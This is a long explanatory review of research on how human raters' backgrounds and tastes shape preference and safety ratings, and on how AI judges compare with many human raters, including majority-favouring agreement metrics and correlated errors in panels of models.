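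In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of emails. Education made a difference here, with college graduates giving scores 0.15 lower than raters who had only finished high school. Black raters again gave higher scores than Asian raters, by 0.19, and people in their early sixties again gave higher scores than the youngest, by 0.25. Both groups may simply tend to choose higher numbers on any scale. That is a simpler explanation than their being both more easily offended and more easily satisfied with people's manners. The study can't rule it out, because it did not estimate each person's general tendency to score high or low.

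That omission also makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Pei and Jurgens controlled for differences between comments but not for differences between individual raters. Each person rated about 50 comments, and the regression treated them as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. Suppose lasting differences between people account for a tenth of the variation that remains. Then 50 ratings from one person carry about as much information about the group as

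50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 8.5

independent ratings. The standard errors would be about 2.4 times too small. After correcting them, the gap in offensiveness between Black and Asian raters would no longer be significant, although the gap between Hispanic and Asian raters still would.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average scores with the scores an earlier project had given the same Reddit comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they inferred that mostly White raters had produced the earlier scores. But a sample that mirrors the US population has far more White raters than Black or Asian ones, so the White average for each comment includes more ratings and is less noisy. That would raise its correlation even if all groups had the same views.

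### Preferences between chatbot answers

Safety ratings are a narrow part of what reward models learn. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most of these people then talked with some of 21 language models. They chose their own topics, but were encouraged to discuss values and controversial issues, and they scored up to four answers to each opening prompt. The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses.

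Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. Their ratings varied more on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Background had some influence on what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birth region affected the choice of each topic, and 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people asked about elections and travel more than younger people did. But 84% of small clusters of nearly identical prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random samples would be. One cluster of people asking whether God exists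 had seven religious and seven nonreligious members. Participants who asked the same question still scored the answers differently.

The models' ranking also varied by region. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. But random draws of 100 people also reshuffled the top ten, so some of this movement is probably sampling noise.

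Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a model chosen by one group suits everyone else. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, selected the model those people scored highest on average, and checked how well it suited others. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Panels of 100 White people chose models that were slightly better on average for the whole population than those chosen by mixed panels, but worse for people who were not White. No panel could have chosen a model that most people preferred, because participants chose even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared among four answers, compared with 25% by chance.

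PRISM's participants could choose only among the answers the models gave. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied how much this limits what a survey can find. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose among a default answer from Meta's Llama model and three answers the researchers curated. Two of the curated answers leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced.

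Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score on each dimension. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, all the models' answers were almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of the human scores fell in the region the models covered.

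This comparison probably overstates how much more people vary than models. If the prompts were divided evenly among the dimensions, a person's score on each one rests on about seven choices. People who picked at random among the three curated answers would average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Some of the human variation is therefore noise. Each model's score has less noise because it averages over many more prompts. However, noise does not explain why all the models lie on the same side.

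In every country, the survey scores had a single peak near the balanced point. People differed widely but did not separate into a traditional camp and a secular one. For these values, a model that gives each person a continuous position seems more natural than a mixture of two groups.

To offer raters more varied answers, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used what they call negatively correlated sampling. Developers normally sample each answer independently, so the answers can easily all express the same outlook. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any particular values. Including one kind of answer then makes another of the same kind less likely. With independent sampling, 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one security-minded answer. With the new prompt,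 these figures rose to 60% and 53%. Making the word choice more random had no consistent effect.

They used this method to build a separate dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. A data-labeling company recruited the raters, so unlike the YouGov sample, they do not represent their countries, although the release includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

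### How much a rater's profile predicts

Differences between group averages show that background matters, but not how much. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, divided the variation in ten sets of ratings into a part that depends on the text, a part that a rater's profile predicts, and a remainder. A profile always included demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits. These are six of their results:

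| What people rated | Text | Rater's profile | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 29% | 2.9% | 68% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 44% | 1.4% | 55% |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 24% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Irony in social media posts | 20% | 9.1% | 71% |
| Social bias in online posts | 73% | 3.1% | 24% |
| Acceptability of everyday behavior | 51% | 0.5% | 49% |

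Hu and Collier report that profiles explain 1.4% to 10.6% of the variation, a range that leaves out the last row of the table. For comparison, the same kind of profile explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Nothing like political parties divides people into camps over whether an email is polite.

The toxicity ratings in the third row come from a large American dataset that Deepak Kumar and colleagues released in 2021. Two other teams used it to predict individual ratings and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

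Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model with a separate output layer for each of 5,002 raters. They added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also tried assigning raters to these groups at random. For women, the accuracy score (macro F1, out of 100) was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with random ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

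Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, gave a language model a written description of each rater to help it predict that person's ratings. Using only the text being rated, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.88 points on a five-point scale. Adding either the rater's demographics or their survey answers about their experiences and opinions of online content reduced the error to 0.79. Adding both reduced it to 0.69, which is 22% lower than with the text alone.

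Orlikowski and colleagues' baseline model had already learned from about 20 ratings by each person, whereas Fleisig and colleagues' baseline had no information about the rater. Knowing that someone is 60 and religious can help predict their ratings when nothing else is known about them, but may add little once their own ratings are available.

Even so, 22% is surprisingly large. According to Hu and Collier's figures for this dataset, profiles explain 10.6 of the 75.7 percentage points of variation that do not depend on the text. Removing that part would reduce the typical error by only about 7%, because error shrinks with the square root of the variance:

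1 − √(65.1 / 75.7) = 0.07

Some of the remaining improvement may come from combinations that Hu and Collier's regression ignored, such as older raters reacting more strongly to certain words. Some may also come from recognizing individual raters. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles belonged to more than one rater, so a full profile usually identifies a single rater. If the same person's ratings appeared in both the training and test data, the model could have learned that person's habits. A direct test of this idea, which gave the model a numerical ID for each profile, was inconclusive. The IDs made the model's predictions worse, perhaps because language models learn more from descriptions than from arbitrary numbers.

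### Large gaps that explain little variance

A clear difference between groups can coexist with a small share of explained variance. Suppose two equally large groups rate an answer, and their averages differ by half a standard deviation, measured within each group. Each group's average is then a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall average, so group membership explains

0.25² / (1 + 0.25²) = 0.059

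or about 6% of the variance. By the same formula, Hu and Collier's range of 1.4% to 10.6% corresponds to gaps of about 0.24 to 0.69 standard deviations.

Group membership is a weak predictor of any one person's scores in this example. If one rater is picked at random from each group, the rater from the higher-scoring group gives the higher score only 64% of the time, assuming scores are normally distributed. A survey with 1,000 people in each group would still easily detect the gap between the group averages, which would be about 11 times its standard error.

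The gap can also have large practical effects. Suppose people report an answer as harmful when they score it more than one standard deviation above the lower group's average. About 16% of the lower group would report it, compared with 31% of the higher group.

The share of variance explained also depends on group size. If the higher-scoring group makes up 10% of the population instead of half, the same gap explains only 2.2% of the variance, because the group has fewer members to contribute to the total. A low percentage is therefore poor evidence that a pooled reward model serves a minority well.

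So the survey results and the prediction results are compatible. A developer checking whether a safety filter suits older users should compare average ratings by age, but one predicting a particular user's preferences should collect that user's own ratings.

### Raters and texts together

Some differences between raters appear only with particular texts, so an average over a whole dataset can hide them. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for example, Black raters flagged comments about Black people more readily. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) searched for such combinations of rater and text characteristics in four English datasets of harmful language. They used up to 19 facts about each rater and over 300 features of each text, from its length to its number of slurs. Their models included a general tendency for each rater and each text, while Pei and Jurgens had included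 one only for each text. Because there were up to 5,264 possible effects, they used a statistical method that pushes small or uncertain effects toward zero, and kept those whose 90% credible interval excluded zero.

In Maurer and colleagues' analysis of POPQUORN, seven effects survived, and none was a rater characteristic alone. Five concerned only the text, such as the number of hateful words. The other two combined a rater characteristic with a feature of the text: hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the effects in the original study may have disappeared because their analysis accounted for individual raters. Their method is also conservative by design, so it could have missed small but real effects.

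No single rater characteristic remained significant on its own in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus either, but the combination of age and politics did. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite patterns and could find no effect.

Another surviving effect in that corpus, an apparent difference in how Hindu raters reacted to misspellings and slang, arose by chance. Texts with many such words happened to go to more Hindu raters, who mostly judged them not hateful. A model trained on these data could learn the same false pattern.

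To see how often such effects recur, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters of the 21-country dataset into two equal groups and analyzed each separately. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both groups. These included the effect of the importance people attach to protecting the vulnerable, but not an effect of abusive words on Egyptian raters, which appeared in only one group. The recurrence rate would probably be lower in a new study with new texts, because these two groups rated the same texts under the same instructions and had nearly the same demographic makeup.

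In the toxicity dataset, only two rater characteristics remained predictors of toxicity ratings in all three samples: whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both predict the ratings well because they are nearly the same judgment as rating toxicity. They do not identify a kind of rater that a developer could recruit in advance.

### Recruitment, noise and the choice of groups

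How researchers select raters can create differences between groups. In DICES, the quality check removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. Latine raters agreed with one another more than any other ethnic group did. Careless ratings reduce agreement, so this may reflect greater attentiveness rather than a more distinctive view of safety. In the 21-country study, raters judged English posts, so low agreement in some regions could reflect difficulty with the language. PRISM recruited only English speakers, all from an online work platform.

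Random error can hide real groups as well. Alpha was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness in POPQUORN, and below 0.2 for most groups in DICES. Take the two groups whose averages differ by half a standard deviation, and suppose that 70% of the variance within each group is momentary error and 30% consists of lasting differences between people. Group membership still explains 6% of the variance in single ratings, but it explains

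0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.30) = 0.17

or 17% of the lasting differences. Hu and Collier's percentages may understate the role of background for this reason. Repeated ratings by the same people would show by how much, but Maurer and colleagues list the consistency of individual raters among the things their analysis leaves out.

The researchers also chose the categories. They ask about age and ethnicity because these are easy to record and matter for fairness, but an analysis can only compare the groups they record. It could miss a group of raters who prefer similar answers but have nothing else in common.

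The disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* suggest that this is often the case. Zhang and colleagues had to infer the causes, since the raters did not explain their choices. Besides length, three of their ten causes concern style. Raters split over formatting, such as lists and headings, in 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Literary taste contributed to 14% and 22%, as when two people preferred different nonsense poems about refried beans. The level of technical detail contributed to 10% in each sample. In another 20% of the MultiPref sample, both answers were refusals and raters disagreed about which was better.

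People who like bulleted lists could form a stable group, even though there is no obvious reason why they should share an age or an ethnicity. Researchers would find such a group by following the same people across many prompts. Community Alignment makes this possible, and its raters also explained their choice in their own words for 44% of the comparisons.

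## AI judges compared with many human raters

Before replacing people with an AI judge, developers usually compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. If the judge agrees with people at least as often as they agree with one another, it seems as good as a human rater. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison and found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. The test is flawed when raters differ in taste, because it favors a judge that ignores minority preferences.

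### Why agreement favors the majority's judge

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A judge that always picks A agrees with 60% of them. Two people chosen at random agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, which happens with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. That is 8 percentage points above the human benchmark, even though the judge never gives the answer that 40% of people would give. A judge that matched the split by picking A 60% of the time would agree with people only 52% of the time, so it would look worse.

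| How people split | Judge that always sides with the majority | Judge that reproduces the split, or a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 52% |
| 75/25 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 82% |

A judge that always picks the majority answer matches individual ratings more often than a judge that reproduces the raters' split. The advantage is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when a quarter of raters disagree with the rest. It grows if developers first merge the ratings into a majority label. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the judge that always picks A then scores 100%, and the judge that reproduces the split scores 60%.

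Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, advise against majority labels when raters can legitimately disagree or when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, missing a comment that 90% of people would flag may be worse than missing one that 60% would flag. They recommend scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. This removes the extra credit that a judge gets from majority labels for always picking the majority's choice. That judge still scores higher when it must give a single verdict, because the majority's choice is the best guess about any one person. If 60% of raters pick A, a judge that always picks A matches a random rater 60% of the time, while a judge that reproduces the split by picking A 60% of the time matches 52% of the time. Reproducing the split is an advantage only if the judge can report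 "60% would pick A" and the scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities.

Resnick and colleagues also measure a classifier by its "rater equivalence", the size of the smallest human panel that outscores it. On the 60/40 item, the majority vote of a three-person panel agrees with another person 53% of the time. Larger panels approach 60% but never exceed it. If agreement is the score, no panel can beat a judge that always picks A, even though that judge's verdicts don't show that 40% of people disagree.

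Published comparisons show how much depends on the choice of benchmark. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56% of the time, while an AI judge matched the majority vote 72% of the time. These figures measure different things. If every pair of arguments split people equally, 56% agreement would correspond to a split of about 67 to 33, and the judge would agree with an individual

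0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33 = 0.57

or about 57% of the time. Most of the 16-point gap therefore comes from comparing the judge with a majority and people with individuals. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured the same effect directly on texts that three people had labeled. Language models' agreement with the majority label was 0.08 higher, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, than their average agreement with the individual labelers. The models' own labels were the same in both comparisons.

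A more extreme case appears in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026). An AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while the experts' scores had a correlation of only 0.158 with one another. An average of 16 people is much less noisy than one person, so the fair comparison is between the judge and a single expert, each measured against such an average. From the correlation between experts, one expert should correlate with the average of 16 others at roughly

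0.158 / √((1 + 15 × 0.158) / 16) = 0.34

The judge still does about twice as well. It tracks what the experts have in common better than a typical expert does, so it is useful for predicting their consensus. That doesn't mean the judge could replace the 16 experts, because most of the variation in their scores was not shared.

Some AI judges agree with people slightly more than people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801 between people, and several models had higher agreement with people, including Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813. The paper suggests that these models may make fewer errors than people do, or that they may follow the majority and miss valid minority views. Both would raise the score, so a higher score doesn't show which explanation is right.

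### Twenty-five ratings per answer

With only three ratings per answer, researchers can hardly tell a 60/40 split from a 90/10 one. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each answer and each pair of answers. They chose 50 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For each request, people scored 15 answers from 1 to 5 (18,750 scores) and compared 10 pairs of answers (12,500 comparisons). The raters often disagreed about which answer was better.

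Jiang and colleagues then correlated the average human scores with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, including GPT-4o. They also tested 56 language models by the probability each model assigned to each answer. The correlations were substantially lower among answers of similar quality and among answers on which raters disagreed most.

Part of this drop would occur even if the judges were equally accurate everywhere, because a correlation depends on how widely the answers vary, and answers of similar quality vary little. If a judge's correlation with people is 0.5 across all answers, it falls to about 0.28 in a subset with half the spread in average human scores, with no change in the judge's accuracy. Averages of strongly divided ratings also vary less, because they can't be close to 1 or 5, and they are noisier. Jiang and colleagues got the same results with other ways of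 choosing the subsets, but any subset of similar answers has a narrow range.

Their measure of disagreement for pairs can also give top scores to pairs on which all raters agree. It adds the share of raters who preferred the less popular item to half the share who called the pair a tie. A pair that all 25 raters consider equal therefore scores about 0.5, as does a pair on which they split evenly.

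The finding still matters for training. Jiang and colleagues used averages because they wanted to know whether a reward model gives similar scores to answers that people like equally well. If it doesn't, training pushes the language model toward some answers even though people like the others just as much.

The study doesn't test whether judges reproduce the spread of opinion. Suppose all 25 raters give one answer a 3. For another answer, 12 raters give a 5, 12 give a 1, and one gives a 3. Both answers average 3, so a judge that scored both at 3 would do perfectly, even though raters disagreed sharply about the second. A direct test would compare the 25 ratings with a distribution of scores from the judge.

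Some evidence suggests that language models can detect disagreement among people if the answer options let them express it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three people and a set of language models answered questions by choosing one of two positions or "uncertain". Every model chose "uncertain" more often when the people had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. This suggests that models do not always impose a false consensus. But "uncertain" does not show how many people hold each position, and most models disagreed with people mainly by choosing it where people had often chosen a position.

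### Fifty-nine of sixty stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) compared an AI judge with individual readers of short fiction. The study tested whether reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, write better stories than similar models without that training. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. Forty pairs compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The readers chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall.

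| Pairs | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning length) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while the readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts pairs and the second counts votes. If readers had favored the reasoning model 55 to 45 on every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would have picked its story in all 60 pairs.

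The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of bias in the judge. Readers leaned toward the model without reasoning training, but the judge picked the reasoning-trained model in 19 of 20 pairs. The judge and the readers agreed on the overall winner only 30% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so the judge did more than amplify the majority's preference. However, the readers' lean was not statistically significant, and some of their votes may have been guesses because the form had no tie option.

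The readers agreed on only 51.9% of overall choices, barely more than chance. Several checks count against carelessness as the explanation. The readers worked at a steady pace and agreed unanimously on three pairs. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed the choice on at least one of the five qualities (kappa of 0.47 to 0.83), which random clicking would not produce. Some seemed to rely mostly on engagement and authenticity, and others on a broader mix. One reader chose the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in 37%. With 60 pairs each, readers with the same taste would usually fall within about 13 points of the average, so the reader at 80% almost certainly had a different taste from the group's.

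The judge had passed a reasonable validation test, in which its scores had a correlation of 0.644 with average human ratings of 97 older stories. The judge consisted of several versions of Llama and Qwen models, each assigned to the qualities it judged best. The researchers used the same ratings to choose the versions, so the correlation is somewhat optimistic. A bigger problem is that the older stories varied much more in quality, since they included work by people and by weak models from 2023. A judge that can separate good stories from bad ones may still be unreliable when comparing competent stories.

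The judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5, and the reasoning model's average lead was 0.41 points, or 0.21 in the DeepSeek pairs. Turning those scores into a winner for each pair made a modest but consistent lead look like near-total superiority. Part of the lead came from style. The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (r = −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But sentence length hardly differed between the DeepSeek models, so the judge must also have responded to something else. All five versions of the judge shared the bias, so combining their votes would not have removed it.

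### More extreme scores than the experts'

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 413 business questions from real European cases. Professional opinion on these questions varies, but some answers are clearly better than others. Forty-seven experts graded answers from six leading models, with two experts for each answer. They scored five general qualities, marked a checklist written for the question, and ranked the answers. This took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then did the same grading.

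In the rankings, the judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.47 between the judge and an expert and 0.34 between two experts. If there were no ties, two experts would put a pair of answers in the same order 67% of the time, and the judge and an expert about 74% of the time. By the same arithmetic as in the 60/40 example, 67% agreement means that experts typically split 79 to 21, so a judge that always followed the majority would agree with an expert 79% of the time. The AI judge's 74% is more than halfway from the experts' 67% to that maximum.

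But the judge's scores were more extreme than the experts'. On the 1-to-5 scale for general qualities, the judge gave the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, an average of 4.54, while the experts gave it 4.14. The judge gave the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, while the experts gave it 3.04. The gap between the two models was 1.82 points for the judge and 1.10 for the experts. This differs from the shifts in severity that researchers measure in language models using item response models, because a more severe judge would lower all the scores.

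Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge correlated highly with people because it used a wider range of scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, and stretching a scale doesn't change the order. A more likely reason is that the judge was more consistent than a single expert in ranking the stronger models higher from question to question.

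The distortion is harmless for a leaderboard because the judge and the experts ranked the six models identically on average. It matters when someone uses the size of the scores. EuroExec counts a question as solved only if the answer averages at least 3 on the general qualities and meets at least 60% of its checklist. The judge marked Mistral Large's checklists 10.6 percentage points lower than the experts did, but Fable 5's only 0.9 points lower, so it would make the weaker model look further from professional standards. Rescaling the scores could correct much of this if other judges behave the same way, but Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge.

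### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared an AI judge with about 1,000 survey participants living in 19 countries. The participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about how a chatbot should respond. The AI judge, called the Model Spec Ranker, was a version of GPT-5 that ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, while disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

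An average of 80% can describe very different populations. Suppose it counts pairs of answers. It could mean any of these:

- On every pair, 80% of people agree with the ranker and 20% do not.
- People are unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.
- The ranker sides with an 85% majority on nine-tenths of pairs, and with a 35% minority on the other tenth.

A developer would respond differently to each population. Rewriting the rules would not help in the second, because no single ranking could satisfy more than half the people on the contested pairs. In the third, OpenAI could improve matters by changing its rules on a few subjects. The gaps are concentrated on certain subjects, which rules out the first population but is consistent with either of the other two.

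The average also doesn't show who disagrees. If three-quarters of people agree with the ranker 90% of the time and the rest agree only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, the average is again 80%. OpenAI used this survey to look for preferences that the crowd shared, and names disagreement among participants as a subject for future research. Looking for shared preferences is a sensible way to find mistakes in a common default, but a group that consistently disagreed with the rest would have little influence on the rules because its preferences wouldn't be shared.

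The ranker is also an imperfect measure of the rules because its underlying model had already learned from human preference data, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI also had a model propose changes to the rules and kept those that raised the ranker's agreement with the crowd. This automated method missed that people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which a researcher noticed when reading the participants' explanations.

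### Forced choices and sets of acceptable answers

All these comparisons assume that each person has one verdict per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A rater may see that a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but have to choose one label. Guerdan and colleagues call this a forced choice. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable.

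In their main example, 20% of raters consider only "toxic" reasonable, 50% only "not toxic", and 30% both. If raters in the last group choose at random when forced to pick, 35% of all raters will say "toxic". Now suppose a developer runs two hypothetical judges on the comment many times:

| | Only "toxic" | Both | Only "not toxic" | Says "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
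| Human raters | 20% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge X | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge Y | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

Judge X has the same response sets (the labels each rater finds reasonable) as the human raters, but always picks "not toxic" when a set contains both labels. Judge Y's response sets never contain both. Three common ways of scoring the judges give different results. Comparing majority labels gives a tie, because people and both judges mostly choose "not toxic". Y looks perfect if the score compares how often people and judges choose "toxic" when forced to pick one label, while X looks perfect if it compares response sets. A platform that wants to hide comments that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic should use X, since Y would leave this comment up.

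Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal raters' response sets (the labels each rater finds reasonable) only if the form has an option for every possible set. A form with only "toxic" and "not toxic" fails this condition, so infinitely many mixtures of response sets could produce the same share of "toxic" answers, such as 35%. Adding a "maybe" option meets the condition if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable.

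In the 60/40 example, the 40% who chose B may think answer A is wrong, or they may find both answers acceptable and slightly prefer B. A judge that always picks A serves them poorly in the first case but barely affects them in the second. Pairwise votes look the same in both cases unless the form lets people mark both answers as acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how often the scoring method would change a developer's choice of judge. They ran nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. A judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than one chosen with response sets. Among eight judges on the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments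 to hide were 30% less consistent with people's.

An important limitation of the experiments is that they simulated the human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed various values for how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When this share was below about 20% to 30%, one ordinary measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution of labels to the judge's, worked almost as well as response sets. Measures based on a single majority label led to worse choices of judge even when the share was small. The practical value of response sets therefore depends on how often real raters find several labels acceptable. For the judges, which answered under both sets of instructions, the share ranged from 10% to 53% on a single fluency task.

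A developer can measure the human share from a small sample. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete response sets. The method assumes that all raters who find two labels reasonable choose between them in the same way. But cautious raters may always choose "toxic" when in doubt and lenient ones "not toxic", so lasting differences between raters could bias this correction too.

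### Tasks on which judges match people well

AI judges agree closely with people on some tasks. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges and five experts rated models' attempts to find scientific laws on whether the answer was valid, whether the model had merely memorized it, and how closely its structure matched the right one. The judges' agreement with the experts' combined labels ranged from a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. This comparison again favors the judges, because they are compared with combined labels while the experts are compared with individuals. But the judges' agreement with each individual expert was also high, at 0.66 to 0.88, so the result does not depend on using combined labels.

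In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to check whether chatbots broke specific rules about social behavior, such as claiming a personal life or offering unrequested flattery. They compared its verdicts with human judgments and concluded that it was reliable. Replacing the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro left the ranking of 26 chatbots nearly unchanged.

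In both studies, the raters decided whether an answer had a stated property, which left little room for their own taste. EuroExec shows a similar contrast within one set of answers. The correlation between two experts was 0.52 on the checklists and 0.29 on the general qualities. The judge's rankings also matched individual experts' rankings slightly better when both sets of rankings came from the checklists. Specific criteria make raters agree more with each other, which raises the limit on how closely a single judge can agree with them.

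However, an AI judge may not match human raters even when they agree closely with one another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two language models as judges, both small enough to run on local hardware. Nine people's ratings of 300 answers had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so any gap between those people and the judges mostly reflects the judges' errors or biases rather than differences in taste. A better model or prompt may fix it.

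People can also agree that an answer breaks a rule without agreeing with the rule. Huang and colleagues wrote their rules with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety specialists, to protect users from unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot could agree with all of the judge's verdicts about flattery and still prefer the answers it marks as violations.

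## Can AI judging be made to reflect human variety?

Developers who want to keep an AI judge without losing minority views can poll a panel of models, train a judge to predict how people's votes would split, show the judge one person's past ratings, or have it apply criteria that many people wrote. Polling a panel is the easiest because it needs no new data from people, but for the same reason it adds little information about them.

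### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote each mistake. If they all make the same mistakes, nine judges may be hardly better than one. Suppose n judges are equally variable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times the variance of one judge's error. A panel of fully independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

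effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They did this for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labeled, and Kohli counted an error whenever a model departed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

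9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected from independent errors. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need human labels to identify that model.

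Using judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from about 0.44 for models from the same company to 0.39 for models from different ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

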